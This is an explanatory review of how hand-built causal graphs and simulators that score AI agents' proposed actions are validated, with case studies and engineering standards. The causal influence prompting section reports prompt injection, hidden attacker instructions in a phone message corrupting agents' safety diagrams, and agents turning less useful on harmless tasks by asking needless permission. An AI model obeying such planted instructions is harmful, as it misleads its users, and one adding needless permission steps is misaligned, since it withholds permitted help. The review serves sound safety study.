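# Validating hand-built causal graphs and simulators that score AI agents' proposed actions

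## What does a model that scores an agent's actions claim, and when is the claim true?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on an outside system, such as by editing files, changing server settings or ordering parts. Some of these actions are hard to undo. One safeguard is to predict what a proposed action would cause before it runs, and to score the action based on that prediction. The prediction may come from a causal graph or simulator that human experts built from their knowledge of the system. We call this graph or simulator the *scoring model*. In the *screening step*, software accepts, rejects or defers the action according to its score.

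A score combines a forecast (the service will probably be healthy in an hour) with a judgement of how good or bad that outcome would be. People may disagree about the judgement, but only the forecast can be checked against data. Validation therefore means checking that the model's forecasts agree with the real world, for a stated use. The main difficulty is that we can observe an outcome only for the action someone took.

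*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) presents the loop as a short algorithm. The agent has an observation of the current state and a list of candidate actions. The planner simulates each candidate for a fixed number of steps, with the action at the first step and no action afterwards. It rejects any candidate that is predicted to break a safety condition at any step. If no candidates remain, the planner defers, which might mean asking a human. Otherwise, it picks the remaining candidate with the best predicted result. Madapathi trained the models on data, but the loop works the same way with a model that experts wrote by hand.

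*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes a fuller version. Its system checks that an action's prerequisites hold before it predicts anything. After the action runs, the system subtracts the predicted state from the observed one and uses the difference in the next decision. This is sensible, but it yields no difference for actions that the check wrongly rejected, because those actions never run. Language-model agents already run against simulators of industrial processes, as *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes.

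### What the scoring model is made of

In an invented example, an agent looks after an online service that sometimes fails, and it proposes restarting the service. Experts drew a causal chain in which traffic (how many requests arrive) affects CPU load (how busy the processors are), CPU load affects latency (how long a request waits for its answer), and latency affects the error rate (the share of requests that fail). They used this chain to build a simulator that predicts whether a failing service will be healthy an hour after a restart.

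The chain is a *causal graph*, a diagram of variables with arrows from direct causes to effects and no cycles. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim. The invented chain has no arrow directly from traffic to latency, so the experts are claiming that traffic slows requests only through CPU load. A graph without cycles can still represent feedback if it puts causes at one time step and effects at the next, as Madapathi does, because arrows that only go forward in time can't form a cycle.

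A graph leaves open how much one variable moves another. A *structural causal model* fills the gap by adding a function for each variable. In the notation of Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, the function is

V_j = f_j(PA_j, U_j),

where PA_j stands for the variable's direct causes in the graph and U_j for random noise, meaning everything else that bears on it. The definition takes the noise terms to be independent of one another. That is a substantial assumption, because a factor outside the graph that pushes on two of its variables at once would violate it.

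*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) explains how an action changes such a model. To set a variable X to the value x by intervention, written do(X = x), one deletes the arrows into X, replaces its function with the value x, leaves every other function unchanged, and computes the rest. In the invented example, suppose somebody holds CPU load at 40 per cent by adding machines. Latency and error rate then change, but traffic does not. If somebody merely observed CPU load at 40 per cent, they would naturally infer that traffic was light. The graph and functions are the same in both cases, but the calculation is different.

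A restart is less precise than holding one variable fixed, and the experts must decide which functions it replaces. Madapathi's experiments suggest that such decisions matter a good deal. One version of the model learned its own internal coordinates, and an action meant for one observed variable did not reliably act on the corresponding coordinate. That version chose worse actions than comparison models with no causal structure.

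A *simulator* is a program that plays a system forward in time. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, write its output at time t as h_t(x_0, a_1:t, U_1:t), a function of the starting state x_0, the actions a_1 to a_t, and the program's own random numbers U_1:t. Each run gives one possible course of events. Repeating the run from the same state, with the same actions and fresh random numbers, gives a distribution, and the share of runs that end well is the predicted probability of success. A structural causal model becomes a simulator when someone runs it, but we can compare a simulator's output with the world even if we can't read a graph off its code.

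A *digital twin* is a simulator of one particular real system or population, usually updated with data from it. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of a report on research needs by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, gives a stricter definition. It requires data from the real system to update the model and the model's predictions to drive changes in the real system. The chapter also reports that several experts told its committee there is no agreed definition. Cornish and colleagues use the term more loosely, for simulation models that predict how a process will respond to interventions. This looser definition is enough for scoring actions.

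The National Academies distinguish validation from *verification*, which is checking that the program computes what its developers intended. In the invented example, verification would catch a bug that treats milliseconds as seconds. It would not catch a mistaken belief about what makes the service slow, because the program could implement that belief correctly.

### Seeing, doing and looking back

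The operators of the invented service logged 1,000 incidents. Engineers restarted the service in 600 of them, and it then recovered in 420 (70 per cent). They did not restart it in the other 400, and it recovered in 135 of those (about 34 per cent).

Those percentages are *associations*, which describe how often recovery went together with a restart among the incidents as they occurred. The screening step requires an *interventional prediction*, P(recovery | do(restart)), which is the share of incidents that would end in recovery if somebody restarted the service in all of them, including the 400 in which nobody did. An *individual counterfactual* goes further and concerns a single past incident. An example is whether the service would have recovered if the engineers had left it alone in a particular one of the 180 incidents where a restart did not help.

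The three kinds of question form a hierarchy that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Wu and Wang write that interventional questions typically look forward, from present observations to the results of a possible action, while counterfactual questions look back at past events. They also state that answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. So a log read as a table of associations, however long, is not enough by itself to answer an interventional question. Determining what would have happened in a given past case likewise takes more than interventional knowledge.

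Several papers use "counterfactual" for quantities that are mostly interventional, meaning they describe what would follow if an agent or a doctor took some action. In medical statistics, *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) lists "causal prediction" and "counterfactual prediction" among the names for estimating a person's risk if that person followed a specified treatment. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) likewise defines counterfactual prediction in terms of hypothetical interventions. Chernozhukov and colleagues call the whole system of equations that results from do(X = x) "counterfactual". *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the results of language-model agents' actions and calls that role "explicitly counterfactual". In work on action scoring, a "counterfactual prediction"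 is usually an interventional claim, and a reader who takes it for a claim about individual past cases will greatly overestimate what the model can tell them.

The individual claim requires more than knowing the interventional distributions, as a small example from Wu and Wang shows. In each of two groups of patients, 40 per cent would survive without a treatment and 60 per cent with it. In the first group, the treatment saves 20 per cent and harms nobody, while 40 per cent live either way and 40 per cent die either way. In the second, it saves 50 per cent and kills 30 per cent, while 10 per cent live either way and 10 per cent die either way. The interventional distributions are identical, so even a perfect experiment that compared survival with and without treatment could not distinguish the groups.

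Pearl's procedure for the individual question has three steps: inferring from what happened which values the noise terms must have had in that case, changing the action, and running the functions again with the same noise. For the invented service, this means working out from a failed restart what was peculiar about that incident, then replaying it without the restart. As Wu and Wang point out, the procedure assumes a structural causal model of how the data arose and noise values that one can recover from it. A simulator could get every interventional distribution right and still replay individual incidents wrongly.

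The screening step mostly doesn't need any of this, because it chooses before the outcome and has only the present state to go on. Wu and Wang describe a possible exception. Ten people look alike on everything recorded, and a treatment raises their average outcome by 0.1, adding 1 for five of them and subtracting 0.8 for the other five. A rule that treats people whenever the average effect is positive would treat all ten and harm half of them. Whether that is an objection to the rule depends on what one values. If only the average outcome counts, treating all ten is still the better choice as long as nobody can tell the two halves apart. If harm that an agent causes counts for more than harm it fails to prevent, the interventional average omits something relevant, and estimating that average more accurately doesn't fix the omission.

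### Why seeing and doing come apart

Chernozhukov and colleagues open their textbook with the prices of 9,212 toy cars on Amazon. They compared each car's price with a stand-in for its sales and found almost no relation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope, on logarithmic scales, ran from −0.008 to 0.050. A seller who raises prices can still lose customers. Cars from a well-known brand, or with characters from a popular television show, sell better at any given price, and their sellers also charge more for them, which hides the sales that a higher price loses.

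This is called *confounding*, which means that some factor influenced both which action people took and how things turned out. The confounding is *hidden* if nobody recorded that factor. The invented log may have hidden confounding too, if the engineers decided when to restart based on something that also affected recovery but that they did not write down.

Confounding is not inevitable. Madapathi states that association and intervention coincide when the prediction accounts for the action and the full state, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. Under that condition, and with enough data on the relevant states and actions, an ordinary predictive model with no built-in causal structure can learn the correct interventional distribution. The condition is easier to meet for an agent that acts only on recorded information than for a log of decisions by experienced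 people, who also act on things they notice that the log doesn't record. A hand-built model can still be confounded even if experts drew its graph, because they will often have set its numbers by fitting them to such a log.

### What it would take for the claim to be true

Cornish and colleagues give the most exact definition of a correct simulator. They call a simulator *interventionally correct* if, for every starting state x_0 (except possibly a set of states with probability zero) and every sequence of actions a_1:T, the simulated course of events has the same distribution as the real one that would follow those actions from that state. Someone with such a simulator could run it many times under each plan, compare the results, and choose the plan with the best prospects. Cornish and colleagues note that this also holds when each action depends on what the agent has observed so far.

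The definition concerns distributions of outcomes, not single cases. Suppose the invented simulator gives a 60 per cent chance of recovery after a restart from some starting state. The experts are then claiming that, over many restarts from that state, about six in ten would be followed by recovery. The result of a single restart can't show whether the simulator is right. Correctness means getting each case right only when the real process has no randomness.

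Interventional correctness requires a model to be right about every action in every state, which is more than most uses need. A simulator fails this standard if it wrongly predicts the effect of ten restarts in a row, even though no sensible operator would order them. People therefore speak of a model's *domain of validity*, the range of states and actions for which they have tested it against reality. To *certify* a model is to show from data that it is right, and to *falsify* it is to show from data that it is wrong somewhere. One wrong prediction is enough to falsify a claim of interventional correctness, but certifying the claim requires showing that the model is right for every state-action pair.

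The standard is rather lax in other respects. A simulator can meet it even if the starting state x_0 omits information that matters for choosing an action. Suppose the invented simulator's only input is that the service is failing, and it always returns the true overall recovery rate for each action. It satisfies the definition, but it cannot distinguish the incidents in which a restart would help from those in which it would not. The definition also covers only the outcomes that the simulator computes. If a restart brings the service back but loses an hour of customers' orders, a simulator that predicts only health can be interventionally correct even though its score does not account for the lost orders.

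### Four ways to be wrong

Since a scoring model consists of variables, arrows, functions and the numbers in those functions, it can go wrong in any of them.

An arrow may be missing or point the wrong way. In the invented service, users may retry failed requests, so errors at one moment add to traffic at the next, but the experts' chain has no arrow from errors to traffic. Or the arrow from CPU load to latency may be backwards, because requests waiting on a slow database pile up and keep the processors busy. CPU load and latency would still rise together in the log, but adding machines to reduce CPU load would not reduce latency, although the simulator predicts it would.

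The function may have the wrong shape even if every arrow is right. Suppose the experts model latency as rising linearly with CPU load, but real latency stays flat until the processors are nearly full and then rises sharply. The simulator will be wrong near the point of failure, which is where an agent would consult it.

Even if the shape is right, the parameters may be wrong. The experts may have put the sharp rise at 90 per cent load when it comes at 75. People usually adjust the parameters when predictions miss, and that can hide the other errors. For example, a model that lacks the arrow from failed requests to new traffic could still reproduce the log quite well if it exaggerated the effect of latency on errors. But it would give a misleading score when the agent proposed to block repeat requests, because that action has its whole effect through the missing arrow.

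Madapathi's experiments make it possible to roughly separate errors in a model's arrows from errors in the rest of the model, because the test systems were synthetic and their true graphs were known. Safety was measured by the rate of unsafe choices, scaled so that 0 is a planner that simulates with the true system and 1 is a planner that assumes actions have no effect. On systems of ten variables, a model given the true graph scored 0.24, and one that had to learn the graph scored 0.25. On systems of twenty variables, the scores were 0.34 and 0.41. Madapathi attributes the gap that remains even with the true graph to functions fitted from noisy observations and to simulations that start from a noisy reading of the current state. The systems were small and artificial, the setting favoured the causal model by Madapathi's own account, and the models were learned rather than hand-built. Even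 so, the result is evidence against treating a model as sound once experts agree on its diagram.

A missing variable is the hardest of the four to judge, because leaving something out is not always a mistake. If the omitted factor affects recovery but did not influence when the engineers chose to restart, and acts directly on only one variable in the graph, it can go into that variable's noise term. The simulator's predictions become less precise but can still be interventionally correct. If the omitted factor also influenced the choice to restart, any function the experts fitted to the log wrongly includes that factor's influence in the effect of the restart.

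## Where do such models already screen agents' actions, and how were the models checked?

Researchers have used simulators of chemical plants, laboratory robots, sorting lines and X-ray instruments to screen agents' actions, mostly in prototypes. Their papers usually report how often an agent's proposals passed the screen or succeeded in the simulator, but those figures mostly measure the agent. There is much less evidence that the scoring model matches the physical system. The most useful evidence comes from a laboratory controller at Google, because its developers measured what happened on real hardware after the simulator approved the agent's instructions.

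### Checking structure and simulating dynamics

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the screening step for an industrial plant as a function:

z_t = V(x_t, â_t, K, M).

Here x_t is the plant's state at time t, and â_t is the action that the language model proposes. K is a knowledge graph, a database of the plant's parts, operating modes and limits. M is the scoring model, which can be a table of allowed transitions between modes or a digital twin. If the verdict z_t is "accept", the software carries out the action. Otherwise it adds the reason for the rejection to the next prompt, and the language model tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional safety routine takes over.

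A *symbolic validator* checks that the plant can reach the proposed mode from its present one, that the named valves and pumps exist, and that their settings fit the mode. These structural checks take almost no computation but ignore how the plant changes over time. A *simulation-based validator* copies the current state into a simulator, applies the action and runs the simulator forward. It accepts the action only if the simulated plant reaches a safe state soon enough, stays there, and keeps every valve and pump within its capacity.

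In the invented example, a symbolic validator would confirm that the server exists and that the operating rules allow a restart from its present state, so it would approve the restart. Thousands of waiting requests would then arrive at once and bring the service down again. A simulation-based validator could catch this problem if the experts had included the waiting requests in the simulator.

According to the tutorial, getting this extra information from even a short simulation takes up most of the time in each attempt, so the agent can make only a few attempts. Vyas and colleagues recommend symbolic checks where the agent chooses among a small set of operating modes, and simulation where it adjusts continuous quantities such as temperature. Most real plants need both methods, applied in stages.

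A symbolic validator is also a hand-built model and can be out of date, but an engineer can compare its list of valves and permitted modes with the plant, entry by entry. Checking a simulator's forecast requires data on what the plant did after an action. For slow actions, the tutorial suggests getting this data by monitoring the plant as the action unfolds and looking for deviations from the forecast. Like the state differences in the first section, this data covers only actions that the screening step accepted.

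### Fault recovery in process plants

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested this design on two plants simulated in Python. One represents a mixing plant in a university laboratory in Hamburg, with four tanks, a main pump, a bypass pump and on-off valves. The other represents a stirred-tank reactor, in which chemicals react while liquid flows in and out. Three conventional controllers hold the reactor's temperature, liquid level and inflow at target values, and the agent may change only the targets. The researchers built these models from mass and energy balances and a diagram of the plant's operating modes.

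The language model plans the recovery and proposes the settings, and ordinary code checks that the simulated plant reaches the intended state without violating safety limits or the automatic locks that block dangerous operations. The code can also limit the recovery time, how far a controlled quantity overshoots its target, and how fast valves and pumps move.

One reactor fault shows why simulating actions is worthwhile. Deposits build up and reduce the cooling system's ability to remove heat, so the temperature keeps rising even with the cooling valve fully open. A lower temperature target would be a valid number, but the reactor couldn't reach it. The action that passed validation was to reduce the inflow, which lowered both the heat from the reaction and the amount of product the plant made.

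Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with each of two small language models. The table gives the number of successful runs.

| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant | Pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing plant | Weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing plant | Clogging | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing plant | Faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing plant | Leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Deposits that reduce cooling | 8 | 9 |
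| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

The failures show what the language models got wrong. With a weakened pump in the mixing plant, GPT-4o-mini kept switching on the main pump when it should have left it off. With a faulty sensor, it chose the bypass route although the normal route still worked. For the reactor, a run counted as a success only if one of the language model's proposals passed on the first attempt or within five retries. If the conventional fallback took over, the run counted as a failure, even though the plant might have kept operating. A low number in the table can therefore mean that the screening step correctly rejected a series of bad proposals.

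The numbers are weak evidence that the simulators are right. In the reactor environment published with the tutorial, the same program serves as both the plant and the digital twin that scores actions. If its formula for heat transfer were wrong, the forecast and the simulated plant would share the error, and an accepted action would still seem to work, no matter how many times the test was repeated.

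Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a representative twin and can check a recovery only for faults modelled beforehand. For a plant that differs from its model, they suggest wider safety margins, recalibration during operation, or bounds on the forecast. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, which covers several industrial prototypes, also lists dependence on precise digital representations among its limitations.

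### A 97.5 per cent pass rate inside a simulator

*From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) presents a prototype procedure for reviewing changes to four simulated robot lines that sort surgical instruments for a hospital. An operator asks for a change in ordinary language, and a language model turns the request into a structured requirement. The system then generates three candidate strategies and runs them in a physics simulator. It discards those that lack complete evidence or violate a mandatory constraint, such as a minimum number of instruments per hour. It ranks the rest by how well they meet the throughput target, and a person makes the final decision.

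The pass rate for placing instruments averaged 97.5 per cent across eight simulation records. A placement passed if the simulated robot left the instrument within 6 centimetres of its target. In one record 8 of 10 placements passed, so all the checked placements in the other seven must have passed. The pass rates exclude instruments for which the check never finished.

This comparison uses the instrument's and the target's positions inside the simulator, so the pass rate measures how well a simulated robot does its job. A simulator that made instruments unrealistically easy to grip could score higher than an accurate one. Ko and Lin say that physical comparisons are still needed to count the strategies that look feasible in simulation but fail on a real line. They also warn that several checks in a row can all accept the same error if they rely on the same biased simulation. Contact forces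 and damage to instruments would need separate evidence.

The simulator has to be more accurate when its forecast is close to the operator's requirement. In one test case, the operator required at least 90 instruments per hour on a line, and the simulator forecast 91.6 for the recommended strategy. If the simulator overstated throughput by 2 per cent, the real line would miss the requirement. In another case, the operator wanted 120 per hour on every line, and all three candidates failed.

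One error in these tests would have gone undetected even with a perfect simulator. An operator asked for instruments other than scissors to come first, and the system translated this as first come, first served. The simulation then showed no deviation from the priority rule, because it applied the mistranslated rule. The strategy was eventually rejected, but for low throughput. Ko and Lin judged that 18 of their 28 workflow cases (64 per cent) met expectations overall. This is well below 97.5 per cent, and both figures are results about the workflow.

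*EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, an instrument that directs intense X-rays onto samples. The simulator gives control programs the same variables as the real hardware and tracks each motor's position. The developers state that it doesn't generate detector images or model exactly how a sample heats up, but they consider it enough for checking the order, settings and timing of commands before an experiment uses scarce time on the instrument.

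They also used the simulator to grade code from more than 30 language models. They ran each program and a reference program in it, recorded every change of state, and aligned the two records. For tasks without temperature changes, the grade was

score = 0.8 × (share of matching state changes) + 0.2 × (timing score).

On 20 harder tasks, the best language model averaged 90.7 per cent, and two beamline scientists scored 93.5 and 84.6. Each score compares two records from the same simulator, so many of the simulator's errors would affect both and cancel out. A high score is good evidence that two programs do the same thing in the simulator. To test the simulator itself, one would align a simulated record with one from the real instrument. Van der Vleuten and colleagues cite earlier work by Muñoz and others that compared digital twins with their physical counterparts in this way, after the event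 and during operation.

### A causal diagram that the agent draws itself

*Causal influence prompting* uses a graph instead of a simulator. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the language model itself draws a *causal influence diagram* before it starts a task. This is a causal graph whose nodes represent decisions the agent can make, outcomes it should care about, and chance events or circumstances it doesn't choose. For an agent that receives a script, the decision is whether to run it, the outcomes are helpfulness and safety, and the circumstances include whether the script is harmful.

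A function checks the diagram for structural faults such as cycles and disconnected parts. Software then turns the diagram into text and puts it at the start of the agent's prompt. The agent must find its current step in the diagram and reason about the consequences of its possible next actions. It may revise the diagram after each step.

This is a much weaker scoring model than a simulator. The text names and describes nodes and arrows, so the agent gets a verbal account of possible consequences but no calculated value of P(outcome | do(action)). The agent itself decides whether to proceed, refuse or ask the user, without a separate acceptance criterion.

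Even so, the agents' behaviour changed considerably. On a benchmark that uses a simulated Android phone, a GPT-4o agent with the diagram refused 80 per cent of the high-risk tasks, 54 percentage points more than with a prompt that told it to consider safety first. In one task, the user asked the agent to share the latest text message, which contained a verification code. The agent with the diagram asked for consent, while the agent with the safety prompt mentioned the risk but shared the message anyway. On a benchmark of harmful code, the GPT-4o agent's refusal rate was 47 per cent with the diagram, compared with 31 per cent with a safety prompt.

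Revision mattered when the danger appeared only during the task. Without revision, the refusal rate on the phone tasks fell from 80 to 37 per cent, but it hardly changed on the code tasks because the danger there was visible from the start. The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. It also made some agents less useful on harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading messages.

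These results don't establish that the diagrams are causally correct. The checking function would pass a diagram with an arrow pointing the wrong way, as long as the arrow didn't create a cycle. The benefit may come mostly from listing "privacy violation" as a possible outcome, regardless of the arrows around it. Hahm and colleagues compared their method with other prompts and with an unrevised diagram. A comparison with deliberately wrong arrows would help show whether the benefit comes from correct arrows or from listing the outcome.

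Letting the agent edit its own scoring model also creates a weakness that a fixed, hand-built one doesn't have. In some tests, a message on the phone contained hidden instructions from an attacker, which sometimes led agents based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams. With Gemini, the method stopped only one of ten such attacks, and the safety prompt stopped none. With GPT-4o, the method stopped seven, and the safety prompt stopped one.

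### Approved in simulation, then run on real hardware

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a controller that Google researchers built for a laboratory robot that moves liquids between containers with a row of pipettes. VERID keeps a digital twin of everything on the robot's work surface, including the volume and contents of each container. An agent writes its experiment in blocks of commands. Before a block runs, VERID copies the twin's current state and executes the whole block in the copy.

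The simulation essentially keeps track of liquid volumes, used pipette tips, the shapes and positions of objects, and elapsed time. It rejects a block that would draw from an empty container, overflow a full one, or make parts collide. In one experiment, the agent tried to lower all eight pipettes into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the eight tips span 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. If those measurements are right, the rejection can be trusted without a physical test.

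Approval is weaker evidence, because the simulator leaves out much of how liquids behave. In the first case study, the agent had to dilute four dyes in eleven steps, halving the concentration each time. The block ran on the robot, and a plate reader measured the colour. The concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 per step for three of the dyes, and 1.6 to 1.8 for the blue one. These errors compound, so eleven steps at a factor of 1.5 dilute a liquid only about 86-fold, instead of the 2,048-fold that halving would give.

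The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator then watched the video and found that dense dye had settled at the bottom of the wells, where the robot was both mixing and drawing liquid, so each step transferred about 70 per cent of the dye instead of 50. Some tips were also partly blocked because they were pressing against the bottom. After the agent raised the tips and changed the mixing, the average factor was between 1.92 and 1.99.

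The second case study began with the rejected eight-pipette move. The agent instead mixed the trough with seven pipettes, leaving the eighth dry. This passed the simulation, but on the robot the eighth pipette then seemed to deliver 28 to 47 per cent less dye than the others. The pipette could have been faulty, or it could have delivered less because it was the only one that had stayed out of the trough. The measurements could not separate these two explanations, which is the same confounding problem that arises in a log of past decisions.

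The agent resolved it with an experiment. With dry tips, all eight pipettes delivered nearly the same amount. When the agent left the first pipette dry instead of the eighth, the shortfall moved to the first. The eighth pipette had been right, and the other seven had added about 41 per cent too much because mixing had coated the inside of their tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the samples. Repeating the original procedure would have given the same wrong answer each time.

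These comparisons are stronger evidence than any success rate inside a simulator because they show particular ways in which approved actions went wrong. They don't show how often this happens. Delley and colleagues give no rate at which the simulation wrongly accepted or rejected a block, and their case studies use only coloured water. On this evidence, it is reasonable to rely on the simulator for whether the tips fit or a container will overflow, but its approval gives little reason to believe that a dilution will come out at the right strength.

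Delley and colleagues say that the model leaves out the film inside the tips and the settling of dye, so agents must learn about these effects from experience. In the current version, the agents store such lessons as written rules and formulas in a separate knowledge base. An agent that reads them can avoid the mistake, but unless somebody also adds the effect to the simulation, it could presumably approve the same flawed procedure from another agent.

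## What do engineers check before they rely on a simulator?

Engineers had routines for checking simulators long before language-model agents existed. The usual sequence is verification, calibration, validation and uncertainty quantification. This sequence helps separate forecasts people can rely on, such as the laboratory simulator's prediction that eight pipette tips would not fit in a trough, from those they can't, such as its approval of a dilution.

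### From the code to the forecast

The National Academies divide verification into code verification, which looks for bugs, and solution verification, which measures numerical error. This error arises because computers usually can't solve a model's equations exactly and instead advance in small steps of time or space. In the invented example, the developers could rerun the restart simulator with steps of 30 seconds instead of a minute. If the predicted chance of recovery fell from 70 to 60 per cent, the 70 per cent figure would have depended partly on the step size. Neither kind of verification requires real-world data, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a webinar on its guidance for makers of medical devices.

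*Calibration* means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits some data. If the experts don't know how long the invented service takes to load its files after a restart, they can choose the value that best reproduces the recoveries in the log.

Validation then compares the model with data that nobody used to build or tune it, which can reveal errors that the calibration data did not. Calibration picks the parameter values that best fit the data, so we should expect a close fit to those data even if the model is wrong. A simulator with as many adjustable parameters as recorded incidents can often match every incident, regardless of which causal arrows it contains.

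The experts might therefore calibrate on the first 700 of their 1,000 incidents and hold back the last 300. If the simulator does badly on those 300 and the experts adjust it until it does well, the 300 have become calibration data, and the experts need new incidents to validate it. The held-back data must also resemble the intended use. A good match during quiet weeks is little evidence that the simulator can predict the effects of a restart at peak traffic. The FDA accepts that good calibration can sometimes support a model's credibility, but often as a complement to validation.

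*Uncertainty quantification* means estimating how far off a forecast could be and how much each source of error contributes. A common method is to run the simulator many times with parameter values drawn from the range that is plausible given the data. The best-fitting values might give a 75 per cent chance of recovery after a restart, while other plausible values give anything from 55 to 85 per cent. A screening step that accepts actions above 70 per cent would accept the restart if it used only the best-fit figure, but might defer if it considered the whole range.

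The tolerable error depends on how close a forecast is to the threshold, as with the sorting line whose forecast only just met the operator's requirement. For a simulation of blood flowing through a nozzle, *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* suggests comparing the gap between simulation and experiment with the gap between the simulation and the level of force that damages red blood cells.

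### When no parameter value is right

Ordinary calibration assumes that the simulator would be correct if only somebody found the right parameters. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan dropped this assumption in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In a slightly simplified form, their model is

y_i = η(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_i.

Here y_i is an observation made under conditions x_i, which can include the action taken. The simulator's output is η, its unknown parameters are θ, and ε_i is random noise. The term δ is the *discrepancy*, the systematic gap between the simulator and the real system that remains even at the best parameter values.

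Since δ is an unknown curve, Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a *Gaussian process* prior. This is a probability distribution over curves, in which a function k(x, x′) states how closely the discrepancies under two sets of conditions are related. If the prior has mean zero and the noise is normal with variance σ², then for any given θ the observations follow

y | θ ~ N(η(X, θ), K + σ²I),

where X stands for all the observed conditions, K is the table of values k(x_i, x_j), and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this likelihood by a prior for θ gives the relative plausibility of each parameter value. For new conditions x, the expected correction is

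E[δ(x) | y, θ] = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − η(X, θ)).

The last bracket contains the simulator's past errors, and the terms before it weight those errors by how closely their conditions are related to x. With the usual choices of k, the weights approach zero when x is unlike anything in the data. The forecast then approaches the uncorrected simulator's output, and the uncertainty about δ approaches what the experts initially assumed. A discrepancy learned only from restarts would therefore barely change the forecast for, say, moving traffic to another data centre.

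Another difficulty is that the observations constrain only the sum of η and δ, so any value of θ can fit them exactly if the discrepancy makes up the difference. Suppose the invented simulator predicts that recovery takes θ minutes per thousand waiting requests. Real recoveries take 25 minutes with 10,000 requests waiting and 45 minutes with 20,000. If θ is 2, the simulator predicts 20 and 40 minutes, and the discrepancy is 5 minutes both times, perhaps because the program needs 5 minutes to start. If θ is 2.5, the simulator predicts 25 and 50 minutes, and the discrepancies are 0 and −5 minutes.

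This hardly matters for forecasts of ordinary restarts, since the two versions agree. But suppose the agent proposes to restart the service on twice as many machines, which halves θ and leaves the discrepancy unchanged. With 20,000 requests waiting, the first version predicts 20 + 5 = 25 minutes and the second predicts 25 − 5 = 20. More records of ordinary restarts can't show which is right, because a discrepancy of 5 − 0.5x minutes, where x is the number of waiting requests in thousands, makes the second version agree with the first at every queue length. A prior that favours small or constant discrepancies would give one version more weight, but only because of the experts' assumptions. To learn θ, they could time how fast the machines process requests, or try the restart with twice as many machines.

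### Comparing a predicted distribution with what happened

A simulator with random numbers predicts a distribution, while each real incident has only one outcome. A *validation metric* summarises the disagreement over many incidents. Scott Ferson, William Oberkampf and Lev Ginzburg proposed one in 2008 that measures the area between two curves:

d = ∫ |F(t) − S_n(t)| dt.

For the restart, F(t) is the predicted probability that the service recovers within t minutes, and S_n(t) is the share of n observed restarts after which it did. Suppose the simulator gives equal chances to recovery times of 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes, and four real restarts took 1, 5, 9 and 13. Both sets average 7 minutes, so comparing averages would reveal no difference, but the area metric is 2 minutes because the real times are more spread out. If the outcome is only whether the service recovered, the metric is the difference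 between the predicted and observed recovery rates.

Even a perfect simulator would rarely score d = 0 on four restarts. To find out how large d tends to be by chance, its developers can repeatedly draw sets of four samples from the simulator's own distribution and compute d for each set.

The formula also assumes that all the incidents began in the same state, but real incidents seldom do. For a continuous outcome such as recovery time, engineers can replace each observation y_i with u_i = F_i(y_i), the simulator's predicted probability of an outcome that low or lower, given how that incident began. The values u_i spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the predicted distributions are right. Clusters at both ends mean that the distributions are too narrow. Pooling the incidents can still hide errors that cancel, such as predicted recovery times that are too short for one kind of failure and too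 long for another.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for comparisons of this general kind. According to ASME (2026), one covers a single variable at a single test point and allows for errors in both the simulation and the measurements. Another combines several variables, places or times into one overall metric.

### How much checking is enough?

The ASME standard V&V 40, published in 2018 for medical devices, links the amount of checking a model needs to what is at stake. It is written for engineers who already know how to verify and validate a model. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* describes it as a guide to how rigorous that work must be.

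Engineers begin with a *question of interest*, the decision or concern that the model will help to settle. The question should be specific and about the real world. In the FDA's webinar, Pathmanathan (2024) gives "Is the device safe?" as an example that is too broad. A better question is whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads it is likely to encounter.

The team then writes down the *context of use*, which states what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will count. Next, it rates the *model risk*, the possibility that relying on the model leads to a wrong decision and then to harm. Model risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision.

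The team uses the risk rating to set *credibility goals*. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists the factors these goals cover, including software quality, numerical error, the model's form and inputs, the samples and conditions in the validation tests, and the relevance of those tests to the context of use. For each factor, the team defines levels of rigour and picks one that suits the risk. In Pathmanathan's example for test samples, the lowest level is a single sample, the middle is several samples but too few for statistics, and the highest is a statistically relevant number. After carrying out the plan, the team judges whether the evidence is good enough for that context of use.

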